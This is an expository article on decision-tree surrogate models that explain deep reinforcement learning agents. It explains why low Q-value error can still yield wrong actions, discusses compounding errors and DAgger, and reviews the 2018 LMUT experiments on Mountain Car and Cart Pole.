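# Fidelity and usefulness in surrogate explanations of reinforcement learning agents

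## What a mimic model is and what its explanations are for

A mimic model, or surrogate, is a simple, readable model that researchers train to copy the outputs of a complicated one. In reinforcement learning, the complicated model is usually a neural network that controls, for example, a video game character or a simulated robot. The network's knowledge is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read. The copy is most often a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Researchers hope that a person who reads the tree will learn something about the network.

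Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed the preceding decade's methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents and found that most imitate and simplify a complex model, while only a minority build a simple one from the start. Researchers can score the imitation in several ways, nearly all of which can run on a computer without human readers. This is convenient, but these automatic scores don't show whether the explanation helps anybody.

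### Agents, rewards and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, it observes the state of its environment and picks an action. It then receives a reward, a number set by the rules of the task, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and explaining a trained agent means explaining this policy.

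An agent that chased only the next reward would fail at any task where the payoff comes late. The quantity it tries to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Anyone who knew the Q-values could choose the action with the largest one in the current state.

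Most tasks have too many states for a lookup table, so a neural network estimates the values instead. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned seven Atari games from the screen image. Its input is the state, here the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It outputs an estimated Q-value for each legal action, and there are between 4 and 18 of these depending on the game. One pass through the network gives all the values, and the agent plays the action with the highest. If the outputs are 61 for "left" and 64 for "right", it goes right.

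During training, the network nudges each estimate towards the reward it has just received plus γ times its own highest estimate for the next state. It also acts at random some of the time to explore. The resulting Q-values are estimates of future reward, and some are poor, so a mimic model that copies them faithfully also reproduces their errors.

### Mountain Car and Cart Pole

Much of the evidence on mimic models comes from two small control tasks. Both are available in the Gymnasium software library (*Gymnasium*, 2024), the maintained successor to the OpenAI Gym toolkit used in earlier studies. The tasks' reward scales run in opposite directions, which makes tables of results easy to misread.

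In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag at the top of the right-hand hill. The state is two numbers, position and velocity. The agent can push left, push right or not push at all. The engine is weak compared with gravity, so a good agent first backs up the left-hand hill to gather momentum. According to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* documentation, the reward is −1 for every time step, and the episode (one run of the task) ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. A score of −120 means the car took 120 steps, and an average of −200 means it essentially never arrived.

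In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged to it. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent earns +1 for each step. According to Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the episode reaches its step limit. The limit is 500 steps in the current version and 200 in the older one, so a score of 195 is nearly perfect in the older version but mediocre in the current one.

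Both scales are in use. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, report Cart Pole scores out of 200. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, count the task as solved at 490. (Their list of thresholds also gives 90 for Mountain Car and −110 for a variant with continuous actions. The two numbers have almost certainly changed places, since ordinary Mountain Car cannot pay a positive reward.)

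### How to make the copy

To build a mimic model, researchers run the agent in its environment, record the states it encounters and its outputs, and fit a readable model to the record. This turns a reinforcement learning problem into ordinary supervised learning, where the states are the inputs and the agent's outputs are the targets.

The record can hold the agent's actions or its Q-values. A mimic model trained on actions learns to classify states by the action the agent takes in them, such as pushing left or right. A model trained on Q-values learns to predict those numbers and, like the agent, picks the action with the largest one. Q-values carry more information because they include how much better the agent rates one action than another. In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) built mimic models of Q-values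 learned by deep reinforcement learning, and believed they were the first to do so.

Which states end up in the record matters a good deal, and different ways of collecting data give different state distributions, meaning that each state occurs more or less often. Liu and colleagues tried two methods. In the "experience training" setting, they kept every state the agent had passed through during training, then computed the trained agent's Q-values for those states. This record is broad, but it includes many states that only a poorly trained agent reaches. In the "active play" setting, they let the trained agent play, with a share of random moves that shrank over time, and fed its output to the mimic model as a stream. Active play also works in the common case where someone has the trained agent but not its training history.

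A third option is to let the mimic model choose the actions while examples are being collected. A tree that learns only from states the agent visits, a method known as behaviour cloning, will make small mistakes that take it into states the agent never reached, where it has no examples to learn from. An algorithm called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") deals with this by training in rounds. In each round, the current tree plays, the agent labels every visited state with the action it would have taken, and a new tree learns from all the examples collected so far.

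Bastani and colleagues' algorithm VIPER also accounts for how much the choice of action matters in each state, since a wrong action is ruinous in a few states but any action will do in many. It weights each recorded state by the difference between the value the agent expects there and the Q-value of the worst available action, so states where the choice matters more appear more often in the training data. After a number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

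Trees trained directly on a task tend to perform worse than trees that learn from a network's predictions. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) compares the two on a different problem, recognizing handwritten digits. A tree trained on the true labels reached at most 94.45% accuracy, while the same kind of tree trained on a blend of the true labels and a network's predictions reached 96.76%. The network itself reached 99.21%.

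### Kinds of tree

The smallest useful tree for Cart Pole has one question and two answers:

```
Is the pole leaning to the right (angle > 0)?
    yes -> push right
    no  -> push left
```

The question is an internal node and the answers are leaves, so this tree has three nodes. It is invented for illustration, but it agrees with the three Cart Pole rules that Liu and colleagues print from one of their own trees. Each of those rules pushes the cart towards the side where the pole leans. Real trees can be this small. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with one question and two leaves for a version of Cart Pole where the cart also had to travel to the right, and it earned the full reward of 200.

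A learning algorithm grows a bigger tree by finding the feature and cut-off value that best separate the recorded examples, splitting the data there, and repeating the process on each part. Kinds of tree differ mainly in what their leaves contain.

A regression tree stores numbers in its leaves. For example, the "yes" leaf above might hold made-up Q-values of 58 for pushing left and 66 for pushing right, each averaged over the training examples that landed in that leaf. The tree still selects pushing right, and the reader can now also see how much higher its Q-value is. But every state in the leaf gets the same two numbers, whether the pole leans by one degree or by eleven. A regression tree therefore needs many leaves to approximate a Q-value that changes smoothly.

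A tree with linear leaves stores a formula in each leaf. The "yes" leaf might predict the value of pushing right as 70 − 80 × angle, which gives 66 at a lean of 0.05 radians and 54 at 0.2 radians, close to the point of failure. The Linear Model U-Tree (LMUT) of Liu and colleagues uses trees of this type, one for each action. Such a tree can typically match a continuous function with many fewer leaves than a tree with constant leaves, but the reader has to work out a weighted sum at the end of the path, with one weight for every feature of the state.

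In a soft decision tree like those Frosst and Hinton built, each internal node computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and converts it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. If only the angle carried a weight, and that weight were 20, a lean of 0.05 radians would send the state to the "yes" leaf with probability 0.73. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities over the possible answers, say 0.9 for pushing right and 0.1 for pushing left. The tree can use the most likely leaf, which gives pushing right a probability of 0.9, or average over all the leaves, which gives 0.68 if the "no" leaf reverses these probabilities. Frosst and Hinton found averaging marginally more accurate but used the most likely leaf, because explaining a single averaged prediction would involve every node in the tree. Giving up a little accuracy for readability in this way is common with mimic models.

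### Scores that need no reader

Four measures account for most of the published results.

- Q-value error is the gap between the mimic model's Q-values and the agent's, which papers summarise as a mean absolute error (MAE) or a root mean square error (RMSE).
- Action agreement is the share of tested states in which the mimic model and the agent choose the same action.
- Reward matching is how close the mimic model's average reward per episode comes to the agent's when the mimic model acts in the agent's place.
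- Model size is a count of what the mimic model contains, such as leaves, nodes, levels of depth, parameters or bytes.

"Fidelity" is a general term for how closely a mimic model's outputs match the agent's. It can refer to Q-value error in one paper and action agreement in another, so a fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

### What an explanation might be for

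If the reward captured everything people cared about, the score would be enough and there would be no reason to read a tree. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traces the demand for interpretation to a mismatch between a model's formal objective and the real consequences of using it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call much the same problem "incompleteness". For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so testing cannot cover them all, and an explanation is one way to reveal the gaps. They add that many systems need no explanation, because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long use has shown that the system works.

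People want explanations for different purposes, one of which is to predict what the agent will do. Under Puiutta and Veith's definition of interpretability, information should reach non-expert users in a form that ultimately lets them predict the model's behavior.

Another use is to find faults. Bastani and colleagues trained a network on a toy version of Pong and extracted a tree with 31 nodes from it. Both played perfectly over 50 test games. An automatic solver then found that the tree could lose from a starting position with the ball near the edge of the screen, where the paddle oscillated and might miss. Bastani and colleagues traced the failure to a region where the tree took a plainly bad action, and added one node at the top to correct it. A second run of the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. This is what one would want from a readable model, but the original network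 did not have the fault. The tree had acquired it in the copying, so someone who studied the tree to learn about the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had it too.

A person may also have to choose between agents. Two agents can earn about the same reward through different habits, and one agent's habits may be much less welcome outside the test environment. Kohler and colleagues list detecting misalignment, where an agent pursues something its designers didn't intend, among the uses of interpretable policies. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretation should supplement win rates and benchmark scores across machine learning by detecting faulty mechanisms and predicting problems before they occur. They require the claims it produces to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and this requirement applies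 to mimic models too.

Software can also check a mimic model formally. A solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that the three-node Cart Pole tree keeps the pole up, though only for the first ten time steps and with a simplified model of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also measured how far a state in Atari Pong can shift before the controller changes its action. This took under 3 seconds per state for a tree, compared with 12 to 649 seconds for a neural network in four states. In a fifth state, the program had found no answer for the network after an hour. Kohler and colleagues object that the times are not strictly comparable because trees and networks need different verification software. That seems right, but the software alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

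However, a proof about the tree applies only to the tree. It is very useful to someone who plans to replace the network with the tree and so doesn't need fidelity. A tree that earns the reward and passes the checks is fine for that purpose even if it disagrees with the network half the time. For someone who plans to keep running the network and wants to understand it, those disagreements are the problem. Papers on mimic models are often written with both uses in mind, and a score that is encouraging for one use can be irrelevant to the other.

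### What it takes to read a model

Nearly everyone in this literature assumes that decision trees are readable. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021), for example, treats the decision tree as a form of knowledge that people can easily comprehend. Lipton denies that any type of model is inherently readable. His test is simulatability, which means that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output.

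Lipton points out that for trees this covers two abilities. One is computing a single output, which means following one path from the top of the tree to a leaf. The other is understanding the whole model. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has 2,047 nodes, but any one prediction requires only ten tests, and doubling the number of leaves adds just one more. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes for a simulated running robot. If that tree were balanced, a person could trace one of its decisions in about a dozen steps. But nobody is going to learn how the robot runs by reading the whole tree. Lipton concludes that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

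Kohler and colleagues used a computer to estimate both abilities. They rewrote each policy as a plain sequence of instructions, then used the time it takes to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. These proxies are sensible, but they don't measure a person's effort directly.

### Testing with people and without

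Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests of an explanation into three levels, according to how much of the real situation they keep.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. If the explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, the researcher has doctors use it for diagnosis and checks whether they catch more errors. A proper comparison includes explanations written by other people. This type of evaluation provides the most convincing evidence, but it is also the most expensive.

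Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must find a change to the input that would alter it. A weaker variant asks people which of two explanations is better, which may test little beyond how appealing the explanations are.

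Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal property, such as the depth of a tree, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, and involves no human subjects. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model. They also allow it when a method is still immature or when human experiments would be unethical.

Q-value error, action agreement, reward matching and model size all belong to this last level, and none of them is enough alone. An exact copy of the network would have no Q-value error, agree with the agent in every state and match its expected reward, but it would explain nothing. A tree with the single leaf "push right" is as small as a model can get, but a person who has memorised it knows almost nothing about how to balance a pole. Useful mimic models lie somewhere between these extremes, and the scores cannot show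 where, because usefulness is a measured improvement in what a person can do.

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim listed which proxy measures suit which real tasks as an open problem. Three years later Puiutta and Veith still found that work on explaining reinforcement learning often neglected the human side. This leaves open how much a good score on a measure taken without people should raise confidence that an explanation will help a person predict the agent, catch its mistakes or choose a better agent.

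## Why a small error in Q-values can still give the wrong actions

Q-value error is easy to compute, since it needs only recorded states and the Q-values that the agent and the surrogate assign to each action in them. A researcher subtracts one set of Q-values from the other. A test on 5,000 Mountain Car states, with three actions each, produces 15,000 differences. Papers usually summarize these as a mean absolute error (MAE), a root mean square error (RMSE), or both.

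### What MAE and RMSE hide

Each error e is the mimic model's Q-value minus the agent's for one pair of a state and an action. With n such pairs,

```
MAE  = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n
RMSE = √( (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n )
```

Both are measured in units of reward, so neither can be compared across tasks. An error of 1 is large when Q-values range from 0 to 2, but negligible when they range up to 500.

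Suppose a mimic model is tested on 100 values and is off by 0.1 on every one. Its MAE and RMSE are both 0.1. A second mimic model is exact on 99 values and off by 10 on the last. Its MAE is also 0.1, but its RMSE is 1.0, because squaring gives large errors more weight. A model that was off by 1.0 everywhere would also have an RMSE of 1.0, so it helps to have both numbers, as Liu and colleagues report them. An RMSE far above the MAE means that a few big errors make up much of the total. Neither number shows which states those errors are in. Both formulas also discard the sign of each error, which matters for the choice of action.

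### Order matters and level does not

A mimic model's action depends only on which Q-value in a state is largest, not on how high the values are. Suppose the agent's Q-values for going left and right are 10.0 and 9.9, and two mimic models try to copy them.

| | Left | Right | MAE | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10.0 | 9.9 | | left |
| Mimic A | 9.94 | 9.96 | 0.06 | right |
| Mimic B | 15.0 | 14.9 | 5.0 | left |

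Mimic A's Q-value error is more than 80 times smaller than Mimic B's, so it gives a reader a good idea of how much reward the agent expects, but it picks the wrong action. Mimic B overestimates the value of both actions by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the comparison and it picks the right one. Someone who reads Mimic B will correctly predict what the agent does next, despite being badly wrong about the reward it expects.

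The action gap is the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, here 0.1. A mimic model will always choose the best action if each of its Q-values differs from the agent's by less than half the gap. Its value for the best action then stays above the midpoint between the agent's top two values, and its values for all other actions stay below it. In the example the midpoint is 9.95, and Mimic A gives the best action a value below it and the second-best action a value above it.

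The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since Mimic B violates it a hundredfold and still picks the right action. With two actions, a mimic model picks the wrong one when its error on the worse action exceeds its error on the better action by more than the gap. For Mimic A, the difference is 0.06 − (−0.06) = 0.12, just over the gap of 0.1.

Gaps this small, relative to the values themselves, do occur in practice. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives figures for an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest. The average state value was about 15 and the average action gap about 0.04. In a state with that gap, the half-gap condition requires every value to be within 0.02, or about 0.13% of the average state value. A mimic model with errors of 1% would look excellent in a table of results, and its errors of 0.15 would still be large enough to reverse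 the choice. (An average gap can of course conceal a few states with large gaps among many where the choice hardly matters.)

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) contains some evidence that small gaps between action values cause reversals. Churn means that a network's preferred actions keep changing during training. It fell substantially under a training rule that artificially lowers the values of worse actions, which widens the gaps. Most of the changes were between actions with different outcomes. The experiments did not involve mimic models, but the mechanism is the same, since a slight approximation error lets a worse action overtake a better one.

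One remedy is to train the copy on probabilities instead of raw Q-values. *Policy Distillation* (2015), which copies one network into another, describes predicting all the Q-values as a difficult regression task. Training on the best action alone is also a problem, because several actions may have similar values. A function called softmax converts the Q-values into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the Q-values, so the pairs (10.0, 9.9) and (15.0, 14.9) both become 52.5% and 47.5%. Dividing the Q-values by a small number first, the "temperature", exaggerates the differences. With a temperature of 0.01, both pairs give going left a probability of more than 99.99%. *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022) justifies low temperatures on the grounds that Q-values often have "very small yet important differences".

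According to *Low Precision Policy Distillation with Application to Low-Power, Real-time Sensation-Cognition-Action Loop* (2018), this training target was the most successful of the three in the original work. But it has a drawback for anyone who wants an explanation. To match those probabilities, the copy's two outputs have to be 10 apart instead of 0.1, so they are no longer Q-values. The reader can see which action scores higher but not how much reward the agent expects.

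### What a wrong action costs

When the gap between two actions' Q-values is small, choosing the wrong one may barely reduce the expected return. If the agent's Q-values are accurate and the mimic model moves right once before the agent takes over from the next step, the expected loss equals the gap, 0.1 out of 10.

Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* uses this to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. If the errors in a state are smaller than half the gap, the agent chooses the right action. Otherwise, the gap is at most twice the largest error, so a single wrong action can't lose more value than that. In a test problem with a chain of 500 states and a discount factor of 0.95, the largest value error after k rounds of calculation shrank in proportion to 0.95 to the power k, and the loss in performance shrank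 roughly as 0.95 to the power 1.85k. After 100 rounds, these rates alone would reduce the error to 0.6% of its starting size and the loss to 0.008%. Farahmand's proof covers only tasks with two actions, and the benefit is large only where small gaps are rare.

Small mistakes add up if the mimic model keeps making them. In a simplified Mountain Car with no step limit and a discount factor of 0.99, if the car is 100 good steps from the flag, the best action has a Q-value of −63.397. Another action leaves the car where it is, which wastes one step and has a Q-value of −63.763, a difference of 0.366. But a mimic model that ranks this action first will choose it again at every step, because the state has not changed. The car will then never reach the flag, and the return will be −100, the lowest possible.

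### The bound of Singh and Yee

There is a limit to how much such mistakes can cost. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, considered a policy that always takes the action with the highest approximate Q-value. If every approximate value lies within ε of the optimal Q-value, then from any starting state

```
lost return ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)
```

where γ is the discount factor. The argument builds on the half-gap condition. When all the errors are at most ε, a worse action can overtake the best one only if its true value is within 2ε of the best, so one decision gives up at most 2ε. The same can happen at the next step, where discounting multiplies the loss by γ, then at the step after that, and so on. The total is 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the limit is 200 times the largest error.

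In the Mountain Car example, the agent chooses the wasteful action if the best action's value is 0.184 too low and the wasteful action's value is 0.184 too high. The bound on the loss is then 36.8, and the actual loss is 36.6. *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023), a set of lecture notes, describes the matching bound for state values as quite likely loose. That is probably true for most tasks, but the loss can come very close to the bound, as it does here.

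The theorem assumes that the task has finitely many states and actions and goes on forever, with γ below 1. Position and velocity in Mountain Car are continuous, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. The error limit ε must hold for every action in every state, and it measures distance from the optimal Q-values, not from the agent's. If a mimic model's Q-values are within 0.1 of the agent's everywhere, and the agent's are within 2 of the optimal ones, ε can be as large as 2.1, and with γ = 0.99 the bound is 420.

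The agent's distance from the optimum is normally unknown. Singh and Yee acknowledge this and suggest estimating the distance from how much the values change in one more round of updating. Using this estimate makes the guarantee much weaker. In the lecture notes' version for state values, the multiplier becomes 2γ/(1 − γ)², or 19,800 when γ is 0.99.

Even a small loss of discounted return can mean complete failure at the task. Singh and Yee give the example of a task whose only aim is to reach a goal. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a policy that reaches it in 50 steps has a discounted return only about 0.005 higher than a policy that never reaches it.

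### Why an average error does not fit the bound

Papers on mimic models report average errors, but using an MAE as ε can make the calculated maximum loss far too low. In the Mountain Car example, suppose the test covers 10,000 Q-values, all exact except for the two that are off by 0.184. The MAE is 0.0000368, so the formula gives a maximum loss of about 0.007. The real loss is 36.6, about 5,000 times larger. One of n values can be off by as much as n times the average error, and the average places no limit on errors outside the test.

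Farahmand proves a bound based on average error. In its simplest form, the loss is at most 4 × C × MAE, with the MAE taken over the states that an optimal policy visits. The coefficient C measures how much more often another policy could visit a state than the optimal policy does, summed over all future steps with discounting. If a poor policy could reach a region that the optimal policy never enters, C is infinite and the bound is useless. A low average error on the states a good player visits therefore guarantees very little about a mimic model that reaches other states.

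In *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, Van Roy reached a related conclusion about models that, like regression trees, divide the states into regions and store one value for each. His performance bounds are better when each state is weighted by how often the resulting policy visits it. His models learn from the task itself rather than by imitating an agent, but the conclusion seems to apply to surrogates too.

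### The mimic model brings about its own states

A mimic model's MAE depends on which states it is tested on. Suppose a Cart Pole model is off by 0.1 when the pole is nearly upright and by 10 when it leans badly. A competent agent keeps the pole upright, so a test on its play might contain 99% upright states and give an MAE of about 0.2. A test with equal numbers of upright and leaning states would give an MAE of 5.05.

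This problem is more than a minor nuisance because the mimic model's actions help determine which states come next, so the states it meets when it acts can differ from those in the test. Given the same start and the same random events, it visits the same states as the agent until their first disagreement. If the two agree in 99% of the agent's states, and each step is independent of the others, the chance of getting through 200 steps without a disagreement is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For 500 steps, it is below 1%. A 90% chance of getting through 200 steps would require agreement of about 99.95%.

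A mimic model that chooses the agent's action 99% of the time still departs from it an average of twice every 200 steps. These mistakes aren't independent and tend to cluster in certain kinds of state, so some episodes may contain many and others none. A single departure may not be serious, but after the first one, the mimic model may be in states that the test never covered.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound so that the extra cost grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the result for a task of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The mimic model's expected total cost exceeds the agent's by at most T²ε, where ε is now the share of the agent's states in which the mimic model picks a different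 action. T is squared because there are T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can add cost on up to T steps.

For 200 steps and a 1% error rate, T²ε is 400, which places no limit on a task whose total cost cannot exceed 200. In the worst case, the mimic model would be wrong at every step from its first mistake onwards. With a 1% chance of that first mistake at each step, it would be wrong on an average of 114 steps out of 200, whereas a test on the agent's states would predict two. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous output. Their formula for it gives about 76 mistakes in 200 steps, fewer than 114 because in this example a second mistake cancels the first.

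These are worst cases, and the penalty will be much smaller in a forgiving task. But the problem also occurs in practice. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that there is often a dramatic difference between a learner's error on held-out data and its performance when it acts, and that this difference recurs in work on self-driving cars.

### How DAgger answers the problem

The mimic model loses less reward if its error rate is low in the states that it visits itself. Ross and colleagues prove that its expected total reward is then at most uTε below the agent's, where u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. In the proof, the agent initially controls the whole episode, and the mimic model replaces it one step at a time. Each replacement lowers the expected reward by at most u times the probability that the two choose different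 actions at that step.

u depends on how easily the agent can recover from a mistake. In Cart Pole, the agent can correct one wrong push while the pole is nearly upright, but when the pole is about to pass the angle limit, one wrong push may lose every remaining step. If u is 3, the extra loss over 200 steps with a 1% error rate is at most 6, compared with the useless bound of 400 from T²ε. If u is as large as T, the bound is no better than T²ε.

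In DAgger, the mimic model plays and the agent labels every state the model visits. This is designed to achieve the lower error rate. Ross and colleagues let the agent share control in the early rounds, because the first few models are so poor that they visit many states that won't matter later. They prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the models has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant.

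In this guarantee, ε is the average error of the best single model of the chosen type over the states from all the rounds. If no ten-leaf tree can imitate the agent well on those states, DAgger cannot produce one that does. The proof also requires a learning method with mathematical properties that the usual procedure for growing a decision tree does not obviously have. The evidence that DAgger works for trees therefore comes mostly from experiments.

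The original experiments used simple linear models as learners. One learned to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space, by imitating a human driver. When it trained only on the human's laps, adding more data stopped helping, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the model that learned only from an expert planner's play often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well in advance, so its play never showed Mario standing right next to an obstacle. DAgger collected examples of this, and the model learned to get free.

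DAgger's advantage was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where it raised the share of correctly recognised characters from 83.6% to 85.5%. This fits the theory, since a model in this task affects its next input only through its guess at the previous letter, which leaves little room for errors to compound.

In a comparison closer to the present subject, Kohler and colleagues distilled neural networks into trees, linear formulas and smaller networks, about 40,000 models in all. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on both classic control tasks and simulated robots. They think this is probably because DAgger trains on the states the mimic model visits. DAgger is also practical for mimic models because a trained network can label any state with little computation, whereas a human expert may tire of labelling thousands of strange situations. It does require a simulator where the mimic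 model's mistakes do no harm.

DAgger still treats every disagreement as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) introduces a version that accounts for how much reward each action loses, and VIPER weights states for a similar purpose when training trees. Both focus training on states where a wrong action loses a lot of reward. Q-value error and action agreement ignore how much a wrong action loses.

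### Perfect and approximate fidelity

None of these problems affects an exact copy. If the mimic model's Q-values equal the agent's in every state, and both break ties in the same way, both choose the same highest-valued action everywhere. They therefore visit each state equally often and earn the same reward on average. This holds even if the Q-values differ, as long as the top action matches in every state the agent can reach. A mimic model that always takes the same actions as the agent never enters any other state.

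An approximate copy of an agent's Q-values isn't guaranteed to choose the same actions. If two actions' Q-values differ by 0.1, errors of 0.06 in opposite directions reverse their order, and one wrong choice can lead to states where nobody has measured the errors. No MAE above zero rules this out unless the researcher also knows the gaps between Q-values and where the errors fall. Liu and colleagues also distinguish perfect from approximate fidelity, and in their experiments some trees with a lower Q-value error than the LMUT earned less reward.

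## Experiments that compare Q-value error with reward earned

In 2018 Liu and colleagues tested the LMUT against five other tree learners on Mountain Car, Cart Pole and Flappy Bird. They measured how closely each tree matched the Q-values of a trained DQN and how much reward the tree earned playing on its own. The six methods differ in both how they learn and what their trees contain.

### How an LMUT grows

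An LMUT begins with a single leaf for each action. It trains on batches of transitions, taken either from the agent's training history or from live play. Each transition records a state, the action taken, the reward, the next state, and the trained agent's Q-value for that action in that state.

The algorithm first stores each transition in a leaf. To find the leaf, it picks the tree for the action taken and follows the yes-no questions down from the top.

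It then adjusts the formula in each leaf by stochastic gradient descent, which corrects the weights a little after each example. Suppose a leaf predicts a Q-value of 60 + 0 × angle, and the agent's Q-value at an angle of 0.1 is 50. The prediction is 10 too high. With a step size of 0.01, the constant drops by 0.01 × 10, from 60 to 59.9, and the weight on the angle drops by 0.01 × 10 × 0.1, from 0 to −0.01. After many corrections the formula settles close to the best straight-line fit for the data in that leaf. (Liu and colleagues print this step with a plus sign, which would make the error grow. They presumably meant a minus.)

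If the corrections don't improve a leaf enough, the algorithm looks for a question that would split the leaf in two. It chooses the question that gives the Q-values on each side the lowest variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For example, a leaf that holds the Q-values −20, −22, −60 and −62 has a variance of 401. A question that separates the first two from the last two reduces this to 1 on each side. Each new leaf inherits its parent's formula and adjusts it to its own data. A leaf can split only once per batch.

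Liu and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares the whole distribution of Q-values on the two sides of a cut, but its running time grows with the square of the number of examples. Variance is much faster to compute, though it isn't ideal for leaves that contain formulas. If the Q-values in a leaf trace a symmetrical V, a cut at the point of the V would let two straight lines fit them exactly. But each half of the V has the same variance as the whole, so that cut doesn't reduce the variance, and the algorithm cuts partway up an arm instead.

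### Error and reward in the 2018 experiments

Three of the five baselines are batch methods, which fit a tree to the whole dataset at once. CART and M5-RT build regression trees with a constant in each leaf, and M5-MT builds trees with linear formulas. The other two, FIMT and its variant FIMT-AF, also use linear formulas but update the tree after every transition.

The training histories contained 150,000 transitions for Mountain Car and 70,000 for Cart Pole. Liu and colleagues divided each history into ten parts and measured the error on parts held out from training. For live play, they used only the methods that can learn from a stream, training on 30,000 transitions and testing on another 10,000. They averaged rewards over 100 games.

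| Task | Training data | Model | MAE | RMSE | Leaves | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | | DQN (the agent) | | | | −126.43 |
| | History | CART | 0.284 | 0.548 | 1,772.4 | −157.19 |
| | History | M5-RT | 0.265 | 0.366 | 779.5 | −200.00 |
| | History | M5-MT | 0.183 | 0.236 | 240.3 | −178.72 |
| | History | FIMT | 3.766 | 5.182 | 4,012.2 | −190.41 |
| | History | FIMT-AF | 2.760 | 3.978 | 3,916.9 | −197.22 |
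| | History | LMUT | 0.467 | 0.944 | 620.7 | −154.57 |
| | Live play | FIMT | 3.735 | 5.002 | 1,020.8 | −189.29 |
| | Live play | FIMT-AF | 2.312 | 3.704 | 712.4 | −196.86 |
| | Live play | LMUT | 0.475 | 1.015 | 453.0 | −149.91 |
| Cart Pole | | DQN (the agent) | | | | 175.52 |
| | History | CART | 15.973 | 34.441 | 55,531.4 | 100.52 |
| | History | M5-RT | 25.744 | 48.763 | 614.9 | 65.59 |
| | History | M5-MT | 19.062 | 37.231 | 155.1 | 49.99 |
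| | History | FIMT | 43.454 | 65.990 | 6,626.1 | 42.88 |
| | History | FIMT-AF | 31.777 | 50.645 | 4,537.6 | 37.25 |
| | History | LMUT | 13.825 | 27.404 | 658.2 | 145.80 |
| | Live play | FIMT | 32.744 | 62.862 | 2,195.0 | 40.54 |
| | Live play | FIMT-AF | 28.981 | 51.592 | 1,488.9 | 29.05 |
| | Live play | LMUT | 14.230 | 43.841 | 416.2 | 147.91 |

In Mountain Car, M5-MT has the lowest MAE and RMSE. The LMUT trained on the same history has about 2.5 times the MAE and four times the RMSE, but reaches the flag 24 steps sooner on average. M5-RT has the second-lowest error but scores −200, which means it never reaches the flag. FIMT sometimes reaches it, although its MAE is 14 times that of M5-RT.

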